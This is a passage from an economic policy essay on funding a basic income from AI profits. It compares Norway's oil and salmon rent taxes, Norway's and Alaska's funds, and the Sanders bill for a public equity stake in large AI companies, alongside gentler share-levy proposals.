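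But the exemption would leave out most of the automation that worries people. A bank that replaced its call centre with AI would pay no tax on the AI it bought, while someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe would pay. Korinek and Lockwood could reply that a broad consumption tax would tax the bank's customers when they spent what they saved. That is a sound reply, but such a tax would make a special tax on AI largely unnecessary.

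Any special tax also needs a definition of AI. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity that produces search results counts as AI use if those results later help to train a model. Revenue is also hard to divide when AI is sold as part of a larger product. A company that sells office software with an AI assistant for 30 dollars a month could attribute 20 dollars to the assistant or only 5, and it would owe four times as much tax in the first case. Britain's digital services tax partly avoids these problems by listing broad kinds of service, and a general consumption tax avoids them completely.

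Competition could also shrink the base of all these taxes. In Wossnig's simulation, the licence fee falls towards zero when free models compete with the foreign owner's. The country then keeps more of its capital without taxing anyone or risking American retaliation, but it collects no AI revenue to pay out as a basic income.

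## Norway's 78 per cent tax on oil profits

Norway taxes the profits of oil and gas companies at a combined rate of 78 per cent, against 22 per cent for other companies. That rate has not changed since 1992, according to *Taxation and investment decisions*. Offshore Engineer's *Norway's Oil and Gas Spending Outlook Shifts Toward 2027* (2026) reports that companies still expect to invest 266 billion kroner (27.8 billion dollars) in Norwegian oil and gas in 2026. The companies cannot take the oil elsewhere but could stop drilling. The design of the tax gives them little reason to stop.

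### How two taxes make 78 per cent

The ordinary corporate tax takes 22 kroner out of every 100 of profit. A special petroleum tax then takes 71.8 per cent of the remaining 78 kroner, or 56 kroner, so the state collects 78 kroner in all.

The two taxes treat investment differently, according to *The petroleum tax system* on the official information site Norskpetroleum. Under the corporate tax, companies deduct the cost of an investment evenly over six years and can also deduct interest. Since 2022 they have deducted the whole cost at once under the special tax, but they cannot deduct interest. If a company makes a loss, the state refunds 71.8 per cent of it the following year.

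In this example, a field costs 6 billion kroner to develop and then earns 1.8 billion a year, after operating costs, for six years. Its owner can set the deductions against profits from other fields. The amounts are in billions of kroner, and a negative tax is a saving.

| | Before tax | Corporate tax | Left after corporate tax | Special tax (71.8%) | Company keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
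| Year 0 | −6.00 | −0.22 | −5.78 | −4.15 | −1.63 |
| Years 1 to 5, each | 1.80 | 0.18 | 1.62 | 1.17 | 0.46 |
| Year 6 | 1.80 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 1.01 | 0.40 |
| Total | 4.80 | 1.06 | 3.74 | 2.69 | 1.06 |

The special tax takes the same fraction of the money in every row, including the first, where the state bears 4.15 billion of the cost, so the company's rate of return doesn't change. The company earns 16.8 per cent a year either way, on 5.78 billion with only the corporate tax and on 1.63 billion with both taxes.

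The tax does leave the company with far less money. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, the field is worth 2.32 billion kroner today before tax and 0.45 billion to the company after tax.

The corporate tax still slightly discourages investment in the least profitable fields, because companies have to wait for some of the deduction. A field has to earn 4.7 per cent more than it would without tax, and the special tax adds nothing to that. The figure was 5.3 per cent in the American example of a 21 per cent tax without expensing, so a 78 per cent tax can deter less investment than a much lower tax that is badly designed.

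A newcomer with no other income would get back 4.31 billion of its 6 billion in cash. When the government proposed the system, EY (2021) noted that such a company would carry the remaining 6.2 per cent of the deduction forward without interest. An unprofitable American AI developer must carry all of its losses forward.

### What keeps the base in place

Oil companies often sell to their own affiliates, which would normally give them a chance to shift profit. Norway prevents this for oil by having a council set "norm prices" from market data, which companies must use in their tax returns. For gas, Norway uses actual sales prices.

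The steady rate also matters because, as with the American server, a company loses if it deducts an investment at a low rate and pays tax on the earnings at a higher one.

High investment under the 78 per cent rate is weaker evidence for the neutral tax than it looks, because some of the recent investment was made under more generous rules. When oil prices collapsed in 2020, parliament let companies deduct 124 per cent of an investment immediately from the special tax, whose rate was then 56 per cent. Together with the corporate tax deduction, that left a company paying about 12 kroner of every 100 it spent, in present value, while it kept 22 per cent of the income, so it could gain from a project that brought in only 56 kroner for every 100 spent. Parliament later reduced the extra deduction, but projects submitted before 2023 could keep using it until production started. Several large developments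 are now nearly finished, and companies expect to invest 237 billion kroner in 2027.

Economists also disagree about whether the special tax causes too much or too little investment. *Investment neutrality in resource rent taxation* (Ahi, Blomgren and colleagues, 2025) revisits the question using the choices companies made.

The revenue is very large but unsteady. The Norwegian Government's *Overview of the tax system* reports that petroleum taxes supplied 32 per cent of Norway's total tax revenue in 2022, when prices were high. That was about 740 billion kroner. Norskpetroleum estimates 374 billion for 2025, and Norskpetroleum's *The government's revenues* gave an early estimate of 291.5 billion for 2026.

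### A fund that pays for public services

A government could not base a basic income on revenue that halves in three years. Norway puts its petroleum income into a sovereign wealth fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, and spends only part of the fund each year. On average over the business cycle, spending must not exceed the fund's expected return after inflation (Oil and Gas 360, *Norway to boost spending from Its $2 trillion oil fund*, 2025). The government estimated that return at 4 per cent in 2001 and lowered the estimate to 3 per cent from the 2018 budget (Norwegian Government, *Fiscal policy in 2026*).

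By October 2026, the fund held almost 23 trillion kroner, about 4 million per resident (Poslovni dnevnik's *Četiri milijuna kruna po stanovniku*). The government proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner in 2027, or 2.7 per cent of the fund (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år*, 2026). A budget deal in November added 7.4 billion (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen*, 2026).

The total comes to about 11,500 dollars per resident, close to the 12,000 dollars per adult in Nayebi's basic income. No other government in these cases comes as close. But Norway spends the money through its ordinary budget, so paying it out in cash would mean raising other taxes or cutting services. The fund also took decades of saving and investment returns to build. A fund that pays out 3 per cent a year has to hold 33 dollars for every dollar it pays. To pay out Nayebi's 3.1 trillion dollars a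 year, the United States would need a fund of about 103 trillion dollars, three and a half times its GDP.

Alaska does pay cash from its oil fund. In October 2026, nearly 600,000 residents began to receive a dividend of 1,000 dollars plus 200 dollars of energy relief (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026)). The total of 1,200 dollars works out to 100 dollars a month, a tenth of Nayebi's payment.

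Alaska has a legal formula for its dividend, but the legislature sets the amount. Keithley (2026), in *PFD cuts leave money on the table*, calculates that the formula would have paid roughly 3,900 dollars per person and that the state kept about 1.8 billion dollars by paying less. Keithley campaigns against such cuts and argues that they cost most Alaskan families more than other ways of raising the money would. Cutting everyone's payment by the same amount takes the largest share of income from the poorest. A government that promised a basic income from AI profits would also be tempted to cut it whenever its budget was short.

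### The salmon tax

Salmon farming is a harder test of a high profit tax than oil, because salmon can grow in other countries' waters or in tanks on land. In September 2022, the government proposed an extra tax of 40 per cent on the profits of farms in Norwegian fjords, which would have brought the total rate, including corporate tax, to 62 per cent. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Resource rent tax on aquaculture* (2022) justified the tax by the farmers' use of public waters under a limited number of licences, and estimated their resource rent in 2021 at 11.8 billion kroner.

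The Oslo Seafood Index fell by 21 per cent in a day, according to *Permanent Repricing or Temporary Shock?* (Guttormsen, Guttormsen and Yahya, 2026). A tax on rent should lower share prices, since owners bear it. Under the proposed tax, they would have kept 38 kroner of every 100 of taxed profit instead of 78, a loss of about half. Share prices may have fallen by less than that because investors expected a lower final rate, or because much of the companies' profit lay outside the tax.

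The loss did not necessarily fall on those who had received the rent, because some farmers had bought their licences at prices that already included the profits they expected. The proposal gave a tax-free allowance instead of a deduction for that price. People who buy shares in AI companies at today's prices would be in a similar position if a government later taxed the rent.

The government lowered the rate to 35 per cent in its bill (The Fish Site's *Norway plans to reduce aquaculture tax*), and parliament set it at 25 per cent in May 2023. The tax applied from January of that year and brought the combined rate to 47 per cent. Like the oil tax, it lets companies deduct investment immediately. It also has its own price council, because farmers rarely sell fish straight from the pen (the Norwegian Directorate of Fisheries' *Resource Rent Tax on Aquaculture*). Each taxpayer's first 70 million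 kroner are exempt.

Companies froze investment during the dispute. The Fish Site reports that Mowi, the largest producer, put new structural investments in Norway on hold. Grieg Seafood shelved a 1.9-billion-kroner plant for raising young salmon, one of many projects listed in *35 mrd på vent* by the industry association, Sjømat Norge. A month after the vote on the 25 per cent rate, only one major farmer had approved new investments, according to Undercurrent News' *Norwegian investments in salmon farming still stalled after new tax* (2023). Investment was still frozen in early 2024, according to Sjømat Norge's *Lakseskatten* (2024).

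In theory, investment should not have fallen, because the state would take the same share of costs as of income, as the Norwegian Government's *Høringsnotat grunnrenteskatt på havbruk* argued. But that protects investment only if the rate stays the same, and three different rates in eight months gave farmers reason to wait. Farmers also had an interest in showing that the tax did harm. The evidence covers only about the first year, which is too short to tell whether investment was delayed or had fallen lastingly.

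Salmon companies also resisted the tax politically by giving 18 million kroner to parties critical of it before the 2025 election, according to Kristiansen and Yttredal (2026, *Lakselobbyen ga 18 millioner kroner i valgkampstøtte*). Parliament has since asked the government to close the price council from 2027, but the government wants to keep funding it (Omre, 2026, *Stortinget ba om avvikling*). Without the council, companies might gain more influence over the price on which they pay tax.

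The salmon tax raised 868 million kroner for 2023 (SalmonBusiness' *Salmon tax fallout*). The economist Skonhoft (2026) writes in *Lakseoppdretterne må betale for seg!* that the government had expected roughly 4 billion, and that 2024 was worse.

Most of the shortfall in the first year came from a lower tax rate and from the way officials counted a production fee. The forecast was based on a 40 per cent rate, and at 25 per cent it would have been about 2.3 billion. It also included the fee, which farmers pay per kilogram and subtract from the new tax, while the 868 million excludes it. On a harvest of 1.5 million tonnes, the fee would have raised about 1.1 billion in 2023, which brings the total to roughly 2 billion.

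In *Fra fordommer til fakta om lakseskatten*, a reply to Skonhoft on behalf of the salmon industry, Langeland (2026) argued that the industry pays three times its share of the economy in tax. It could still be paying too little, since an industry that earns a lot of rent should pay more than its share.

### Which parts of an AI company stay put

SalMar, another large salmon farmer, denies that its industry is "location-bound" (Fish Farmer's *SalMar warns tax will damage investment*). AI companies could more justifiably deny that some of their assets are tied to one place.

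| Asset | How tied to a place | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radio spectrum | Completely | A licence is valid only in the country that issues it |
| Grid connection and site | Very | The owner cannot move them, and replacements can take years to obtain |
| Data centre building | Very, once built | Abandoning it is expensive |
| Installed chips | Loosely | They wear out fast, and the owner can put the next set elsewhere |
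| Staff | Loosely | Families and visas hold people back, but a few dozen researchers can move |
| Chips on order | Hardly | The buyer can change the delivery address, if export rules allow |
| Model weights | Hardly | The owner can copy them or sell them to a subsidiary |

A company with machines in one country may still be able to earn some of its rent in another. Suppose a billion-dollar data centre would earn 130 million dollars a year at a Finnish site with cheap power and 120 million at the best site abroad. Investors require 80 million, so the rent in Finland is 50 million, but only 10 million of it comes from the site. The company could earn the other 40 million abroad. If the foreign country charged no tax, Finland could take at most a fifth of the rent before the company left. A 78 per cent tax on the rent would leave the company with 91 million, compared with the 120 million it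 could earn abroad.

An oil company that gives up a Norwegian field loses the rent from it, because the oil stays under the seabed. It can invest the money elsewhere, but if it has enough capital for every good project, it would earn only a normal return. Expensing and refunds would not protect a tax on AI in the same way, because another country could still offer a better deal.

A government could tax AI profit as Norway taxes oil profit only if most of the rent came from something the government controls. That could happen if AI models became cheap and interchangeable while electricity remained scarce. Much of the rent would then go to whoever held the grid connections and sites, and the government could tax it heavily or auction the rights. It could also check the price of computing against what cloud companies charge, much as Norway's council does with oil. If a few companies' models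 remained far better than the rest, the rent would come from the models' weights, which have no market price and can be moved abroad. The government could instead tax AI sales to customers in its country, who cannot move so easily, but that risks American retaliation.

The government would also have to keep the rate steady long enough for companies to trust it, and it would have to share their losses. Under Norwegian rules, the developer in the earlier example, which loses 10 billion dollars a year for four years, would receive 28.7 billion dollars in refunds before paying any tax. If it then failed, the public would not get that money back.

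## Taking shares instead of taxing profits: the Sanders bill

A government can take shares in an AI company instead of taxing its yearly profit. On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would give the American public half the shares in every large AI company. The plan builds on *Sharing the Algorithm*, in which law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose a tax that AI companies would pay in shares.

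The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Sanders was its only sponsor, and by August it had not moved beyond the Senate Finance Committee, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Half of every large AI company

The tax would apply to any company with annual sales of more than $200 million from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robots or large AI models. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) names Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell among the companies the tax would cover. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to split them off, so that the public received shares only in the AI part.

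Each company would issue new shares to the government once. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and someone who had owned 10 per cent would then own 5 per cent. The new shares would match the existing classes, so if a founder held shares with extra votes, the government would get the same number of those shares.

The president would appoint a seven-member commission from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The commission would vote the shares and choose as many directors as its votes allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even if doing so reduced the company's profit. Bearer-Friend and Polcz had not envisaged a controlling stake. With half of the votes, the commission would fall just short of control but could block any decision that needs a majority.

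The shares would go into a fund. Each year Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on cash payments to everyone and on services such as health care and housing.

### Is it 1,000 dollars each?

Sanders's summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, estimates that the fund would start with 7 trillion dollars. That implies the companies are worth 14 trillion dollars in all, though the summary doesn't list them. Five per cent of 7 trillion is 350 billion dollars, or about 1,020 dollars for each of roughly 342 million Americans, so the arithmetic is right if Congress spends all of it on cash payments.

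The payment would be 85 dollars a month, and the 350 billion would cover 11 per cent of Nayebi's basic income. To cover all of it at 5 per cent a year, the fund would need 62 trillion dollars, and the companies would have to be worth 124 trillion.

The payments would rise and fall with the companies' share prices. The table shows the payments if the companies lost 10 or 25 per cent of the value Sanders assumed in June.

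| Fall in value | Fund (trillions of dollars) | Yearly payments (billions) | Per person (dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.00 | 350 | 1,020 |
| 10% | 6.30 | 315 | 920 |
| 25% | 5.25 | 263 | 770 |

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says that if the companies lost value, they "would bear the losses, not the federal government". The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but if their value fell by a quarter, every resident would still lose $250 a year.

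Turning the shares into cash would also be hard. Sanders told reporters that the payments would come from dividends, and acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable, as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports. Every share of a given class earns the same dividend, so to pay the fund 350 billion dollars, the companies would have to pay out 700 billion in total. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together earned 508 billion before tax in their latest financial years, and they are spending heavily on data centres.

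The fund could sell shares instead. The bill provides only that no payment may require a sale, although Roll Call reports that the fund would not be allowed to sell. If the fund sold 5 per cent of its holding every year, its half of each company would shrink to about a quarter in 14 years, and the public would lose the votes attached to the shares sold. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest borrowing against the shares, which works only as long as the shares gain more than the interest costs.

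Reason argues that the bill would depress the value of the companies it taxes. Issuing free shares would by itself halve the price of each share but leave the company's total value unchanged. However, directors who put other goals ahead of profit could well lower that value, and each 10 per cent fall would cut the yearly payments by 35 billion dollars. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept a lower return because they also want public influence over AI. That is reasonable if the main aim is to regulate the companies, but it makes the fund a poorer way to pay for a basic income.

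### Why shares are harder to escape than a profit tax

A share in a parent company is a claim on the profit of the whole group. If the group books 10 billion dollars in Ireland instead of the United States, its shareholders still own the money, minus any Irish tax. The fund would gain from profit shifting, because it would own half of any tax the company saved. If the company avoided American tax, the government as a whole would still lose, because the Treasury would give up a dollar for every 50 cents the fund gained.

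A company also can't avoid the fund's claim by retaining its profit. If it earns 10 billion dollars and keeps the money, it should be worth about 10 billion dollars more, and half of that increase belongs to the public. The public can't spend its half until the company pays dividends or the fund sells shares.

In other respects a free stake closely resembles a tax. Let D₁, D₂ and so on be the payouts that investors expect from a company's existing business each year, and r the return they require. The company is worth

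V = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + …

A free stake of s is therefore worth sV. A tax at rate s on every payout would collect sD₁, sD₂ and so on, and the value of that revenue today is

sD₁/(1 + r) + sD₂/(1 + r)² + … = sV

The owners keep (1 − s)V in both cases. A company that pays out 8 billion dollars a year indefinitely is worth 100 billion at a required return of 8 per cent. Half of its shares would bring the public 4 billion a year, the same as a 50 per cent tax on payouts. If the company keeps one year's 8 billion and earns 8 per cent on it, later payouts rise to 8.64 billion a year, and the public gets 4.32 billion of that through either the shares or the tax. The owners therefore have no reason to reinvest less, as in the new view of dividend taxes.

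The stake would come on top of the corporate tax. If a covered company paid an effective rate of 14.5 per cent, taking half of the remaining profit would raise the public's share to 57 per cent. In Nayebi's more optimistic case, the public needed only a third, but that was a third of all capital income, including income from companies the bill would not cover. The government would also lose the tax that private owners would have paid on the fund's half of the dividends.

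### A project has to be worth twice its cost

The equivalence applies only to assets the company already has. With an ordinary stake, investors who later buy new shares pay the market price and keep what those shares earn, so the original levy costs them nothing. The Sanders bill would remove this protection by requiring a company to issue a free share to the fund for every share it later sold to an investor or gave to an employee.

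Suppose a company is worth 1,000 million dollars, half of it public, and sells new shares for 100 million to pay for a project worth V. Afterwards it is worth 1,000 + V, and the private owners together still hold half. They break even only if that half covers the 500 million they had before and the 100 million they added:

(1,000 + V)/2 = 600, so V = 200

Under this rule, a project has to be worth twice its cost before anyone will buy shares to fund it. If investors require an annual return of 8 per cent, a project that earns the same amount every year has to earn 16 per cent of its cost. If the company pays for the project out of profit or with a loan, the fund bears half of the cost, and the project only has to be worth what it costs. The rule would therefore hardly affect Microsoft or Alphabet, which can pay for much of their equipment from profit, but it would be very hard on young developers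 that depend on outside investors. It would also double the cost of paying staff in shares.

Without this rule, a company could issue cheap shares to insiders until the public's half had shrunk to a small stake. But requiring free shares only when a company issues shares to others below market value would prevent that without punishing investors who pay full price.

### The ways out that remain

A covered company could not escape the bill just by moving its legal address. The bill would treat its new foreign parent as American if the old shareholders still held more than half, or if the group was run mainly from the United States and did at least a quarter of its business there by one of several measures. A group with substantial operations in its new home country would be exempt from this rule. Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to drive AI companies offshore, and it could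 not stop American founders from starting their next company in London. Foreign companies can also be covered, but the United States could hardly make a Taiwanese chipmaker issue shares to it.

New companies would owe the tax once their AI sales passed the threshold. A company with 199 million dollars in sales would owe nothing, while one with 201 million would owe half its shares. Early investors would take this into account. Suppose a start-up has one chance in ten of being worth a billion dollars and is otherwise worthless. Ignoring the delay before any payoff, it is worth 100 million today without the tax and 50 million with it, so a founder who needs 60 million would be unable to raise it. Each company would pay the tax only once, but the tax would discourage investment in new companies for as long as the law lasted.

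Splitting companies up would also create new transfer prices. If the bill forced a company to separate its AI business from its advertising business, the same shareholders would at first own all of the advertising company but only half of the AI company. If the AI company then undercharged the advertising company by 10 billion dollars, those shareholders would lose 5 billion on their AI shares and gain 10 billion on their advertising shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz warn of this kind of manipulation when the public owns a stake only in the AI part of a business. The fund's directors could object, and the bill would bar the two companies from sharing directors, but someone would still have to determine the right price for an AI service that few others sell.

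Private companies are easier to tax this way than through a wealth tax paid in cash, because the government can take half of the shares without valuing the company. It needs a valuation only to calculate the 5 per cent payment, and the Treasury could base that on the price from the most recent share sale. If the Treasury valued the fund's stake in a private company at 500 billion dollars but the stake was really worth 350 billion, the payment would be about 7 per cent of the true value.

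The most serious problem may be that investors would expect the government to take shares again. Because a levy on existing assets comes too late to discourage the investment that built them, a later government would be tempted to repeat it. Suppose investors see a one-in-ten chance each year that the government will take half of what they own. They expect to keep 95 per cent of their money, so an investment has to earn 13.7 per cent to leave them the 8 per cent they require. Three different proposed tax rates in eight months made Norwegian salmon farmers hold back investment, even though the tax applied only to profit.

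### A tax or a confiscation?

The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a law blog's response to Sanders's first outline of the plan, argues that shares are private property and that seizing half of them is plain confiscation. If calling the seizure a tax made it constitutional, the post argues, the government could take over a house by calling that a tax payable in land-use rights. The post emphasizes that the shares would give the government control, which an ordinary tax does not.

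Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that issuing new shares only dilutes the value of existing shares and does not confiscate them. They also cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they add that the court allowed this because the shells were "ordinary articles of commerce", and argue that shares are too. They concede that nobody has tested whether listed shares are interchangeable enough to qualify.

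The shells are a weak precedent for this bill because they carried no votes. But Congress could tax payouts at 50 per cent, which would cost the owners of existing assets about as much, so the bill seems more open to challenge over the form of the stake than over its size. A stake without votes would be easier to defend and pay the same dividends, but Sanders would lose the public control he wants.

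The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct tax" among the states by population, which would be unworkable for a tax on AI companies. The bill calls its tax an excise, which is exempt from this rule. Bearer-Friend and Polcz consider the scope of the rule far from certain, but they acknowledge that people will probably see their tax as a property tax in its economic effect, and opponents would surely quote that in court.

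Sanders argues that the levy is justified because companies trained AI on humanity's books, music and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. The Volokh Conspiracy objects that nearly everything people make, including houses and refrigerators, relies on earlier knowledge, and that writers whose work was stolen should sue for damages. Damages would at least go to the people who were harmed. Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that lawsuits are unlikely to compensate most creators, and that much of the training data came from the public at large.

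Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects to the comparison with oil funds because Norway and Alaska built theirs on resources that the government already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). He also doubts that a government could regulate AI companies neutrally while owning part of them. Funding a basic income from the shares would worsen this conflict of interest, since a safety rule that cut the companies' profits would also cut everyone's payment.

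### Gentler versions

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a smaller levy in the 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would give a public fund shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value every year, and owners of private land would pay 2.5 per cent of its value in cash. If the fund kept all of its shares, it would own 22 per cent of each company after ten years and half after about 27. Because the levy recurs, it also falls on new investment. An investment would have to earn 10.8 per cent to leave its owner 8 per cent, equivalent to a tax of about a quarter on the return. That would discourage some projects, but investors would know the rate in advance.

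By 2026, Altman was suggesting much less. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, describes a plan for leading AI companies to give the US government 5 per cent of their shares. If all the companies in Sanders's estimate did so, a yearly payout of 5 per cent would come to about 100 dollars a person. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, call the voluntary approach a mistake and suspect that companies would want lighter regulation in return.

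A windfall clause commits a company in advance to giving away part of any enormous profits it later earns. Researchers at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI proposed in 2020 that AI developers adopt one, for example on profits above 1 per cent of world output. That threshold is now more than a trillion dollars a year, over six times Alphabet's annual profit. A company might agree because signing costs it little while such profits remain unlikely. But a rival that refused to sign would keep all of its windfall, and a basic income funded this way could not start until a company that had signed earned such profits.

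*A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne 2026), by a British member of parliament, proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would share in the gains when public money, data or infrastructure helps a company make a profit. Grid connections are the clearest example. Byrne reports that 315 data centre projects have applied for a connection and that Microsoft has been offered dates as late as 2033. A company might gladly give up some shares to connect sooner. But the fund should insist on shares in the parent company, because a group could use transfer prices to move the profit out of a British subsidiary that only ran the servers.

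The table shows how much each version takes from the owners of a company worth 100 dollars.

| Version | Taken from owners | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders bill | 50 | Transfers wealth |
| Altman's 2021 levy | 2.50 in the first year, and more every year | Transfers wealth |
| Voluntary gift of 5% | 5, minus any favours in return | Transfers a little wealth |
| Windfall clause | Nothing unless profits become enormous | May transfer wealth later |
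| Byrne's fund | The stake, minus the value of the public help | Transfers wealth only if the stake is worth more than the help |
| Purchase at market price | 0 | Spreads risk |

A government that buys AI shares at the market price takes nothing from their owners. Suppose it borrows a trillion dollars at 4 per cent and buys shares that it expects to return 8 per cent. It can expect to gain 40 billion dollars a year, but that gain only compensates taxpayers for the risk they now bear. If the shares fell by a quarter, taxpayers would be 250 billion dollars worse off. Norway's fund also buys shares at market prices, but with oil money instead of debt.

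Such a purchase could still be worthwhile as insurance. People who live on wages and own no shares would lose the most if AI replaced them, and a public holding would gain value in just that case. But the share price already reflects the profits investors expect, so the public would gain financially only if AI companies earned more than expected.
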